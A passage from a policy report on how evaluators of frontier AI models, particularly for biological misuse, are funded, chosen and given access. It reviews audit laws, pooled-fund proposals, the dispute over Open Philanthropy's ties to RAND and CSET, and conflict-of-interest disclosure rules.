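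A 2026 Illinois law uses part of this remedy. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the law lets AI developers pay their auditors, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have any other financial interest in the other.

### Pooled funds

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The leading companies would then pay roughly $10 million to $50 million each, similar to the audit fees of large US companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

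A shared fund would remove the most direct tie between evaluators and the companies they test. An evaluator that criticised one company wouldn't lose that company's payment, and the company couldn't look for a milder evaluator. But the companies would still provide most of the money, so their shared interests would remain. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could set up the fund and provide its first money, which would give the industry influence while the rules are being written. Each company would also still control access to its own models.

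No such fund for routine testing appears to exist. The closest is the AI Safety Fund, which supports research but doesn't assign evaluators to new models.

Brundage and colleagues mention other ways to collect the money, including an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator, and payment by insurers. They find insurers promising because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. This incentive is weaker for biological weapons, because an insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion has little financial reason to care whether an attack would cost $10 billion or $1 trillion. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these options yet, because there is little evidence of how well they work.

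### Public funding

SecureBio has European and US government contracts, and METR has a small contract with the European Commission. Public money can replace payments from AI companies, but it can't by itself give evaluators access to the companies' unreleased models.

Government testing doesn't guarantee public results. The US centre tested the biological abilities of GPT-5.5 before release, using a version from OpenAI that refused fewer requests. OpenAI summarised the outcome in its own system card, reporting no broad increase in biological capabilities relevant to national security compared with a version of GPT-5 without refusals. SecureBio, with OpenAI paying its costs, published far more about the same model.

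A government could fix much of this by paying an evaluator for several years under a contract that requires a public summary of every assessment, even when the results are awkward for the minister or the company.

### Legally required access

Kaufman thinks the best available remedy, though not a great one, is for governments to require AI companies to give evaluators access. Official rules could then specify which payments and donations are acceptable. He doubts such rules would ban a grant like the Foundation's, though he has an interest in this question too.

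The European Union has gone furthest. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can request access to general-purpose models when it enforces the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can also comply with the Act by signing the voluntary Code of Practice, which requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models. A company is exempt if it shows that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or that it couldn't find a qualified evaluator, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The second exemption may matter a lot in biology, where there are few evaluators. As of January 2026, Meta and Chinese AI companies had not signed the Code, according to Brundage and colleagues.

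Illinois law requires developers to give auditors all the materials they reasonably need. US federal arrangements for testing models before release are voluntary, and California and New York ask large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors, as Latham & Watkins explain.

If such a law says only that a company must admit some qualified evaluator, the company can drop SecureBio after a harsh report and choose another, so evaluators would still compete to please companies. That pressure would fall much further if a regulator assigned the evaluator, or if the company had to give a public reason for turning one away. The law would also have to say which version of the model evaluators get and for how long, because a week with a fully safeguarded model might count as access without showing what the model can do.

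A different legal change, "safe harbours", would protect researchers from legal action when they look in good faith for flaws in products that anyone can already use. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that speakers at a 2024 workshop wanted this protection. Outsiders could then check a product without asking the company first, but they still wouldn't get access to unreleased models or models without safeguards.

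### Auditors who don't need repeat business

An auditor that knows it can't be hired again has less reason to please the client. Koivula and Tlaie would therefore require evaluators to stop working for a company after a set period, as auditors of UK-listed companies must. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, since hoping for a job at a company can also give an auditor reason to please it.

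Rotation is difficult in a field this small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on testing the most advanced AI models, across every kind of risk. If three organisations can test for biological misuse and each gets a two-year turn, an evaluator will return to the same company four years after its last turn ended. Each change also brings in a team that doesn't know the company's systems and may miss things the old one would have caught.

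Brundage and colleagues would combine independence rules with much deeper checks. Their auditors would have access to internal records and staff, and would look at how the whole company makes safety decisions, including how it uses unreleased models. The proposal has four levels of assurance, the first of which matches the best current practice. At level 2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. At level 4 an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do levels 3 and 4. An official body would set standards and could disqualify bad auditors.

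Even a fully independent evaluator can be wrong if it has to take the company's word for which safeguards are running. Of the remedies, only this proposal addresses that problem. Its contributors include staff of METR and Apollo, which could gain work from a larger audit industry, although contributors didn't necessarily agree with every claim.

The Illinois law will be the first large trial of compulsory audits in the US. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they complied with the law and whether their internal controls work, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The audit doesn't test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so a company that followed the rules could pass with a dangerous model. DLA Piper (2026) adds that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted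 reports. Because the developer chooses the auditor, a firm that keeps its client happy can expect to be hired again each year.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What gives the evaluator access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 | OpenAI, with SecureBio's agreement | OpenAI, at cost | OpenAI's permission |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, with METR's agreement | METR's donors, with free use of models | OpenAI's permission |
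| Koivula and Tlaie's pooled fund | The fund | Mainly AI companies, through the fund | The company's permission, unless a law requires access |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer | State law |

None of these arrangements has both an evaluator chosen by an outsider and access guaranteed by law. A government could provide both by assigning evaluators for a fixed term, paying them from a levy on all large developers, and requiring the companies to give them access to their models. Evaluators would then depend heavily on the government, so, like public institutes, they would need a legal right to publish without a minister's permission.

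## The dispute over RAND, CSET and their donors

Since 2023, politicians and journalists have argued that funding ties make research on AI risk less credible. Their main target is Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, whose chief funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. They claim its grants to RAND, CSET and others put sympathetic people near lawmakers and led to rules that suited certain AI companies. Many of the ties are real, but there is much less evidence that the money changed policy or that the companies benefited.

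### The Horizon fellowships

The charge reached a wide audience in October 2023, when the news outlet Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). The article discussed the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places people with technical expertise in government offices and think tanks. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for Horizon's first group of fellows.

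The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay the salaries of people who work temporarily in government. Horizon fellows worked for four senators with prominent roles in AI policy, and one fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, and at RAND and CSET.

The placements and the early funding are well documented, but the claim that fellows moved legislation towards the donor's views is an inference. Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy web page saying fellows were expected to help with "drafting legislation", but he identified no provision that a fellow changed. Several of the offices replied that fellows worked under senior staff or that the senator made the decisions.

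Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because fellows worked on subjects in which their funder had a policy interest. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals, did not direct fellows to particular offices and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. However, in a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". It added that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview.

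Horizon's later record is mixed. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some fellows have published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI. But one fellow worked on "supporting export controls" for a House committee, and another studied whether such controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks. Many effective altruists favour limits on chip exports to China, so some fellows worked on policies that mattered to people in the donor's movement.

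In a Fortune summary of Bordelon's article, Lazzaro (2023) called the influence covert. That goes too far, because Horizon listed its fellows on its website and Open Philanthropy published many of its grants. But a visitor to a senator's office might not know who was paying the adviser in the meeting. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where fellows came from. This would solve that problem whatever effect the fellows had on policy.

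### RAND's part in Executive Order 14110

Jason Matheny, RAND's president, supplied some of the best evidence that the organization influenced President Biden's 2023 order on AI. According to the Washington Examiner, he told an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week".

Politico reported in December that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4 of the order, which covers safety and security. Senator Ted Cruz repeated this in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) and added that the order contained all six recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate panel in September 2023. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Both accounts could be true, since a recommendation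 may come with suggested wording.

Section 4 of the order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. According to the text in the Federal Register, this included any tests of whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to develop or obtain biological weapons. RAND does this kind of testing itself, so it had an interest in the policy regardless of who its donors were. It also had relevant expertise, and advising the government is its main business.

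Critics connected the drafting to Open Philanthropy's gifts. In April 2023, the month of the first RAND gift, Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the founder of eBay. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, stressed that it was "not a RAND report", and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the proposal was not final. Its spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said the gifts did not influence RAND's recommendations.

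The timing is weak evidence of influence. Alstott may have been working on the proposal before the money arrived, though he may also have known a gift was likely. The request for secrecy is a better reason for criticism because it made it harder for outsiders to see who was proposing a major policy to Congress.

Matheny's role at Anthropic was a clearer conflict of interest. In September 2023 he joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors and eventually a majority. For about six weeks before Biden signed the order, he had a formal role in governing an AI company while the think tank he led was helping to write rules for such companies. Hiday said that RAND had reviewed the position for conflicts, and Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested, but a tie can affect someone's judgement even if they don't profit from it.

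Matheny left the Trust in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Cruz still described Matheny as a member in his September 2024 letter.

### The House committee's letter to NIST

On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST about its plans for AI safety research. NIST staff had told the committee's staff in November that they intended to give grants to two outside groups, apparently without a competition. NIST then did not mention the planned grants at a public meeting or a later briefing for congressional staff, according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, another Politico article.

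The lawmakers did not name the two groups. Politico reported that RAND was one of them, relying on two anonymous sources: an AI researcher and a policy professional at a major technology company. The committee's spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny it, and RAND did not respond to questions about a partnership. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions.

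The lawmakers complained mainly about procedure and scientific quality, and their complaint would have applied regardless of who funded RAND. They wrote that AI safety groups often "hide behind secrecy" and fail to provide evidence for their claims. In a footnote, they cited a recent RAND report on AI and biosecurity, probably the interim red-team report described earlier, as an example of work without academic peer review. The criticism was fair at the time, but RAND published the missing comparison the following month.

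RAND's *How We Are Funded* for 2025 doesn't list NIST as a client, though it does list another part of the Commerce Department. It includes only that year's larger clients, so NIST could have given RAND a smaller grant or an earlier one.

### Senator Cruz's letters

Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, opened an investigation in July 2024. He wrote to four agencies to ask which of their AI staff had come from outside organisations, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. The White House had said that agencies had completed every task due within 180 days of the order but had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. Cruz suspected that borrowed staff had done much of the work.

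He had no count of those staff, which is partly why he wrote. In the letter to the Commerce Department, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he acknowledged that agencies could also have paused other projects or given existing employees more duties. But he was right that the records had a gap. Agencies do not have to report assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to the government's central personnel office, so there was no simple way to check his suspicion.

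Cruz then claimed that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from inside the government. His evidence included press reports about Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Both were wealthy individuals with AI interests rather than AI companies. Concern about the practice was neither new nor limited to Republicans. Winters (2022), a lawyer at a privacy group, had criticised Schmidt's philanthropic initiative in *Playing Both Sides* for indirectly paying staff in Biden's science office.

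In his September letter to Matheny, Cruz called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. That is wrong, because its money came mainly from Moskovitz, not from either company. But it did have ties to both. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. When Bordelon wrote his article, Luke Muehlhauser, a senior officer at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that the OpenAI payment was a grant for safety work, not an investment, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic.

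Cruz also accused RAND of helping the administration censor social media. He cited Homeland Security contracts for research on misinformation, but these don't show that RAND censored anyone. By the end of the year he had asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign groups, including the UK's Centre for the Governance of AI, should have registered as foreign agents (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024)).

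According to Bordelon, both committees involved, House Science and Senate Commerce, had Horizon fellows, and Senate Commerce later hired its fellow full-time. He does not say which party's staff the fellows worked with.

### From CSET to the White House

In April 2026, the Washington Examiner published details from documents it obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny, who had founded CSET, worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. While there, he used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy.

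CSET depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy at the time. But the documents show that Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it every month. So taxpayers paid for his White House work, unlike that of a fellow whose salary Horizon covers. Because Buchanan was on leave from Georgetown, he might still have had a reason to stay on good terms with the donor behind his old project, but nothing in the Examiner's account shows that this affected his decisions.

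The Examiner bases its case for influence on the limits on advanced chip exports to China. Buchanan helped to design them, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls. The company's support years later doesn't show that anyone adopted the policy on its behalf. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

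Staff also moved between AI companies and the government's testing institute. Paul Christiano had led a team at OpenAI and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. He left the Trust in April 2024 to head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. These roles gave him experience that was valuable to an institute that tested both companies' models, but they also gave him closer ties to the companies than a Horizon fellow would have through a donor.

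### Did the money produce policy that favours certain firms?

The critics' main charge is right only if the donor's money changed what officials did and the resulting policy helped the companies he had a stake in. The order of events matters for the first condition.

| Date | Donors and AI companies | Officials and policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy gives OpenAI $30 million | |
| 2019 | CSET opens with $55 million from Open Philanthropy | |
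| Early 2021 | Moskovitz invests in Anthropic | Matheny and Buchanan enter the White House |
| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy makes its first gift to RAND under Matheny | Alstott circulates his licensing proposal |
| September 2023 | Matheny joins Anthropic's Trust | Alstott testifies to the Senate |
| October 2023 | | Biden signs the order |
| January 2024 | | RAND publishes its final red-team result |

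Open Philanthropy paid for CSET's launch about two years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, so it could not have made that grant to raise the value of his shares. Open Philanthropy was already funding work on AI safety in 2017. Moskovitz says he invested in Anthropic for the same reason he gave money away, to make AI safer, and in 2023 he promised to return any gains to his philanthropy. People should be cautious about a donor's account of his own motives, but the order of events is consistent with his. Timing alone can't rule out a financial motive for the RAND gifts, because he owned Anthropic shares when Open Philanthropy made those gifts.

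The officials' careers also suggest that the donor supported people who already shared his concerns. Alstott had worked with Matheny in the White House before RAND received the gifts. Buchanan says he has spent his whole career trying to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. But he spent part of that career at CSET, a donor-funded workplace, so his own views can't be fully separated from its influence on the basis of his record.

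The null result from RAND's red-team study is better evidence of independence. But RAND published it three months after Biden signed the order, so it is stronger evidence of independence in RAND's research than in its policy advice.

It is also unclear who would have gained from licensing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that it would entrench a few leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, because few others could meet the requirements. Open Philanthropy replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden those companies and spare smaller ones.

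Either could be right, depending on where the rule starts to apply. Suppose compliance costs $2 million a year. That is 0.1% of the budget of a company that spends $2 billion a year, but 20% of the budget of a start-up that spends $10 million. If every developer has to comply, the rule favours the large company. If the rule exempts the start-up, only the large company pays, though the start-up may have to pay later as it grows.

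The order required reports rather than licences. The requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only very wealthy developers could afford. Most of the direct cost would therefore have fallen on the companies that Cruz said the order protected. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so some smaller biology developers might also have had to report.

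The companies also disagreed with each other about licensing. OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly supported it, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Moskovitz's documented shares were in Anthropic, whereas his main financial links to OpenAI were the 2017 grant and an investment Altman had led in his software company, Asana. A company can benefit from a rule it opposes, but Clark's position is hard to reconcile with a plan to enrich Anthropic through licensing.

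Chip controls are an even weaker example of a favour to one company. They could help any American AI developer that competes with Chinese ones, and they cost American chipmakers sales. National security hawks also support them, as the Examiner itself notes.

The Trump administration has sharply criticised effective altruists, yet by May 2026 it was reportedly considering government oversight of advanced models. Fortune (2026) attributes the change partly to concern about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Governments can evidently arrive at similar policies without staff who share Open Philanthropy's views, although in this case Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, supplied some of the evidence.

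The record supports the claim that Open Philanthropy increased the number of people in Washington who worried about catastrophic AI risks. That could have influenced which policies officials considered, even if everyone involved was sincere. There is much less support for the claim that anyone designed those policies to make Anthropic or OpenAI richer.

### The critics' own interests

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, accuses Open Philanthropy of using "propaganda money" to turn Americans against AI. He cites a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for this gap to show the effect of one donor. Fortune (2025) notes Sacks's close ties to Silicon Valley investors, who could profit if AI companies faced fewer rules. Open Philanthropy said it supported nonpartisan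 work on both the risks and the benefits of AI.

The AI industry also pays for political campaigns. Build American AI, which campaigns against state AI laws, is the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, an industry-backed political fund. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* examined an earlier project run by Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer. The non-profit behind that project received money from undisclosed donors and paid more than 75% of its budget in 2022 and 2023 to a consultancy where Leamer had been a vice president. Politicians who want to know who pays for AI policy work should ask both sides the same questions.

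Some critics had a professional interest rather than a financial one. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Politico that Open Philanthropy was diverting Congress from the harms AI was already causing. He had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which addressed many of those harms, so he was also competing for Congress's attention. His criticism could still be right, and he may have worked on the blueprint because he already held those views.

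In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass extended the argument to evaluators, claiming that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares had helped fund METR through his philanthropies and that this gave METR a conflict of interest in judging Anthropic's models. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports the claim without checking it. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that the shares had not gone to Coefficient Giving itself. METR refuses money from AI companies, but a complete answer to Bass would also need to include how much of its philanthropic income comes from donors whose wealth depends on those companies.

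### What happened to the order

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and, according to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), told officials to end Biden's measures for regulating advanced AI. The order's requirement that developers report their biological tests therefore ended little more than a year after it began, too soon to tell whether it would have favoured large companies.

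Other parts of the biological work survived. The National Academies published the study that the order had requested, and the AI Safety Institute continued to test models under a new name, with developers now taking part voluntarily. The June 2026 order gave the government a new role in testing models, but its published aims centre on cybersecurity (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

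### Changes to funding and disclosure

The grants continued despite the dispute. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more money in 2024 and 2025, and Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, though some of the Horizon money may have come before Bordelon's article.

Some practices did change. Matheny left Anthropic's Trust in the same month as the House letter and Politico's report on the executive order. Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. RAND also disclosed more about its funding. It credited unnamed "RAND supporters" in its January 2024 red-team report, but named its philanthropic donors in the 2026 study of AI agents. Public criticism may have contributed to all three changes, but only the timing links it to Matheny's departure, and RAND has not publicly said that the dispute led to the fuller statement.

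Anthropic's Trust later appointed the head of another think tank, Richard Fontaine of CNAS, which Open Philanthropy has also funded (Anthropic). His appointment recreated the conflict of interest that Matheny resigned to avoid, since CNAS also advises the government on AI.

The best-supported complaint in the dispute is about missing information, which would be easy to fix. Agencies and congressional offices could publish a list of staff paid by outside organizations, with each person's employer, main funders and subject of work. The public could then see whether someone paid by a donor was working on a rule that affected the donor's investments, without waiting years for a newspaper to obtain the documents.

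## What researchers are asked to disclose

Medical journals usually require researchers to list grants, consulting fees, shares and board seats, but researchers who post the same study on a company website may not have to list anything. Most tests of AI models for biological misuse appear on company or think-tank websites or on preprint servers, so the strictest disclosure rules rarely apply to them.

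### Who has to follow each rule

| Rule | Who it covers | Mandatory? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical journal editors' form | Authors at member journals | Yes | Each journal |
| US Public Health Service rule | Institutions that apply for or receive its research money | Yes | The institution and the funding agency |
| National Academies' conflict rules | Members of study committees | Yes, partly by federal law | The Academies and the agency that commissions the study |
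| NeurIPS funding disclosure | Authors of accepted papers | Yes | Conference organisers |
| arXiv | Authors of preprints | No funding or conflict statement needed | Nobody |
| RAND's funding statements and screening | RAND's own research | Yes, within RAND | RAND |
| AEF-1 standard | Evaluators that adopt it | Only for those that adopt it | Mainly the evaluators themselves |
| SecureBio's and Apollo's policies | Their own work | Self-imposed | SecureBio and Apollo |
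| STREAM | Anyone who chooses to use it | No | Nobody, but outsiders can score reports |
| Canadian and international guidance | Evaluators of AI models | No | Nobody |

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has the most detailed rules for authors. In an editorial for the committee, Miller, Pinborg and colleagues (2020) explain that it adopted a standard form ten years earlier so that authors would report their ties uniformly. Member journals require the form, and ICMJE encourages other journals to use it. Authors send it to the journal, not to ICMJE (ICMJE, *Disclosure of Interest*, 2021), so enforcement depends on each journal's editors. Until May 2025, ICMJE also kept a public list of journals that claimed to follow its recommendations.

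Deliberately omitting a tie that the form covers is misconduct, according to a version of ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* from before the committee's January 2026 update. A journal can correct or retract a paper over such an omission. An AI company that publishes a study on its own website, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4 trial, faces no comparable penalty.

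US researchers who receive federal health research money must also report financial interests above a threshold, generally $5,000, to their institution. The institution decides whether a conflict exists and how to manage it, so readers may never see the original disclosure. This Public Health Service rule covers grants, cooperative agreements and research contracts. Sanford Burnham Prebys, a medical research institute, implements it in its *Financial Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024). Some of RAND's health projects may fall under the rule, but its study of AI agents probably doesn't, because RAND paid for it with gifts and its own income.

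The National Academies' rules have unusual legal force. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires the Academies to try to keep anyone with a relevant conflict of interest off a committee that advises a federal agency. They can appoint such a person only if they publicly disclose the conflict and decide that it is unavoidable. An agency may not use advice from a committee set up in breach of these rules, so the sponsoring agency also has a reason to care whether the Academies comply.

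NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires authors to declare their funding and competing interests in the final version of a paper. The version that reviewers read omits these declarations to keep the authors anonymous. This protects authors from prejudice but prevents reviewers from looking harder at choices that suit the sponsor. arXiv, the preprint server where many benchmark papers first appear, doesn't require these disclosures, which helps explain how papers on the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark could appear without mentioning the Frontier Model Forum's grant.

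### Money for a study and money for an organisation

ICMJE asks that a paper's funding statement cover only direct support for the work. A grant that pays for one author's time should be described that way, not as funding for the whole study. ICMJE updated its guidance on reporting support in January 2026 and now explains in its annotated recommendations that authors shouldn't list funders that didn't contribute, because that would be misleading (ICMJE, 2026).

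This rule makes sense for an organization like RAND. If every RAND paper on AI and biology listed the US Air Force as a funder, readers would think the Air Force had paid for research it had nothing to do with. But the rule can also hide relevant funding. A laboratory might get most of its budget from one donor, use a small grant from another for a study that interests the main donor, and name only the small grant in the funding statement.

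The ICMJE form partly fills this gap. Authors list all support for the study since they began planning it, then their other grants and contracts from the past 36 months, according to a completed *ICMJE Disclosure Form* (2023). They can specify whether the money went to them or to their institution. The form covers non-profit funders as well as companies, and authors are told to list any tie they are unsure about.

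The form also defines relevant ties broadly. In its example, researchers writing about high blood pressure should declare ties to every maker of drugs for it, including drugs the paper doesn't mention. By the same reasoning, someone who tests only OpenAI's models should disclose a grant from Google, because a bad result for OpenAI could help its competitor.

RAND discloses donors without using this form. Lee and colleagues name the philanthropic supporters of their study, including Coefficient Giving, and point to a full list of donors to their research centre. RAND also says that it screens for conflicts of interest, but the statement at the front of the report doesn't describe what the screening covered or found, so readers can't tell from it whether an author owns shares in an AI company.

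STREAM's summary checklist also has no item on funding or conflicts of interest, though it covers the number of questions, how people graded the answers, and which safeguards were on. This is surprising, because *STREAM (ChemBio)* uses the tobacco industry's selective funding of sympathetic scientists as a warning about misleading safety claims. The omission does less harm when a developer reports its own tests, since everyone knows who the developer is, than when the report includes an outside evaluator's result.

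### Payment by the company being tested

SecureBio promises to disclose in every public report whether it received funding for the assessment, and it also promises to disclose other relevant conflicts. It presents the funding disclosure as one way of following AEF-1, a standard it developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. The standard therefore appears to directly cover payment by the tested company, but SecureBio doesn't describe any penalty for a member that breaks it.

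Apollo accepts payment under a testing contract but refuses grants and investments from any organisation that it tests or expects to test. SecureBio's published principles don't include that ban, but they rule out payments that depend on the result and prohibit AI developers from having organisational or financial control over SecureBio's work.

Suppose a developer offers $1 million for unrelated research on air filters. SecureBio could accept if the developer got no control over its assessments and the money didn't depend on a result. Apollo would have to refuse if it tested that developer's models or expected to. The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio resembles this example, although the Foundation and OpenAI the company are separate organisations.

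Apollo's rule removes a financial tie that readers would otherwise have to evaluate, but a company could still be generous by overpaying for a test. If a test is worth $200,000 and the company pays $500,000, the extra $300,000 works like a grant. Apollo Research says it generally asks for fair market value, which should prevent this. But so few firms sell these tests that an outsider would struggle to judge what price is fair, though publishing the price would help.

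Apollo's refusal of investments became more important in January 2026, when it announced it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Such a company can sell shares, so without this policy an AI developer could become a part-owner of its own evaluator.

Government guidance on payment is vaguer. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists conflicts of interest among the minimum facts that evaluators should report, including their relationship with the developer or with the organisation that uses the model. Conflicts are missing from the five "key takeaways" at the top, so someone who reads only the summary could miss the recommendation. The institute doesn't specify how much detail to give, so an evaluator might comply by writing "We have a commercial relationship with the developer" without saying whether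 the developer paid $5,000 or $5 million.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public testing institutes, published its guidance in July 2026, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). *Best Practice* tells third-party evaluators to consider business objectives when they work for private firms. But its advice on planning, running and checking tests includes no rule about disclosing who paid for them. An evaluator could follow all of it and publish a model's exact version and settings without mentioning that the developer was a client.

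The network may have left funding out because its document covers only tests that a computer can mark, and excludes uplift studies, red-team exercises and the interpretation of results. Canada is a member of the network and its institute does recommend disclosing conflicts of interest, so the two documents, neither of which is binding, are probably meant to complement each other. UK AISI describes the Canadian post as a case for maximum transparency, with exceptions for sensitive details.

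### Shares, jobs and beliefs

Authors list shares, stock options and leadership roles in other organisations on the ICMJE form, even if the roles are unpaid. If Jason Matheny had written a medical paper about AI models while he was a trustee at Anthropic, he would have had to list the role even though Anthropic describes its trustees as financially disinterested. This is better than asking only about money, since people can feel loyal to an organisation that doesn't pay them.

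ICMJE names employment as one of the most obvious financial relationships, but the form has no separate line for a former job, so authors would have to put it under "other financial or non-financial interests". The form covers the previous 36 months and doesn't mention job offers. An evaluator who tests a company's model in June and starts work there in August could leave out the new job without clearly breaking the rule, although the advice to list doubtful cases suggests that they should include it.

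Apollo removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company being tested. This gives more protection than disclosing the interest at the end of a report, because someone with shares can't influence a test they don't work on. It is unclear from the published rule whether an accepted job offer counts as a financial interest. A job offer should count, since a future salary may be worth far more than a few shares.

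Reviewers can have conflicts too. RAND's report on AI agents names Sana Zakaria as a peer reviewer, and she had written about the Global Risk Index, which Lee and colleagues used to choose tools for their test. She was an obvious person to ask because she knew the subject well, but she also had some interest in seeing others use the index. Under ICMJE's rules, reviewers must tell the editor about any tie that could bias their opinion, and should decline to review the paper if there is potential for bias. Because RAND published the reviewers' names, readers can consider whether any of them had a conflict, which they can't do when a journal keeps reviewers anonymous.

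ICMJE also recognises academic rivalry and intellectual beliefs as possible conflicts. In biosecurity, a scientist who has spent ten years warning about engineered pandemics may find it hard to accept that AI adds little to the danger, and one who has dismissed those warnings may have the opposite difficulty. Asking every author to list their opinions wouldn't help much. More practically, the National Academies treat a strong opinion as a bias, distinct from a conflict of interest, and balance it by appointing people who disagree.

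### Access, review and redaction

Access to a model before its release can affect a study as much as money can. The ICMJE rules closest to this issue concern access to data. Authors should state whether they could see the study's data, how much they could see, and whether they still have access. The January 2026 update recommends that contracts with sponsors expressly guarantee access to the data. When academics work with non-academics, at least one academic should have looked at the original data and been able to take part in the analysis.

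These rules were not written with AI models in mind. Researchers who have all the data from a drug trial can usually check the main result, but those who have every answer an AI model gave may still be unable to find out whether a different version would have answered more dangerously. SecureBio's rules fit this problem better. SecureBio discloses which versions it received and how long it had them, and it says in its public report if the access was inadequate. STREAM's checklist includes the exact version, the safeguards in place, and how long the testers had to interpret results before the model's release.

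ICMJE also asks for a statement of the sponsor's role in the design, analysis and writing, and of any restrictions on publication. If the sponsor had no role, authors should state that. Hong and colleagues came close to this standard in their laboratory trial by disclosing that their funders had advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The ICMJE form would probably also have required them to list free access to models as study materials.

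The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) advises authors not to sign contracts that prevent them from publishing when and where they choose. An advisory board that can block publication, like the one in that trial, seems to conflict with this advice. So does METR's agreement with OpenAI, which gave the company's staff the right to approve METR's post. The advice works well in medicine, where hiding a result usually harms patients, but biosecurity studies can contain information that is dangerous to publish. A better rule for biosecurity would let outsiders delay or cut dangerous details but not suppress the main finding.

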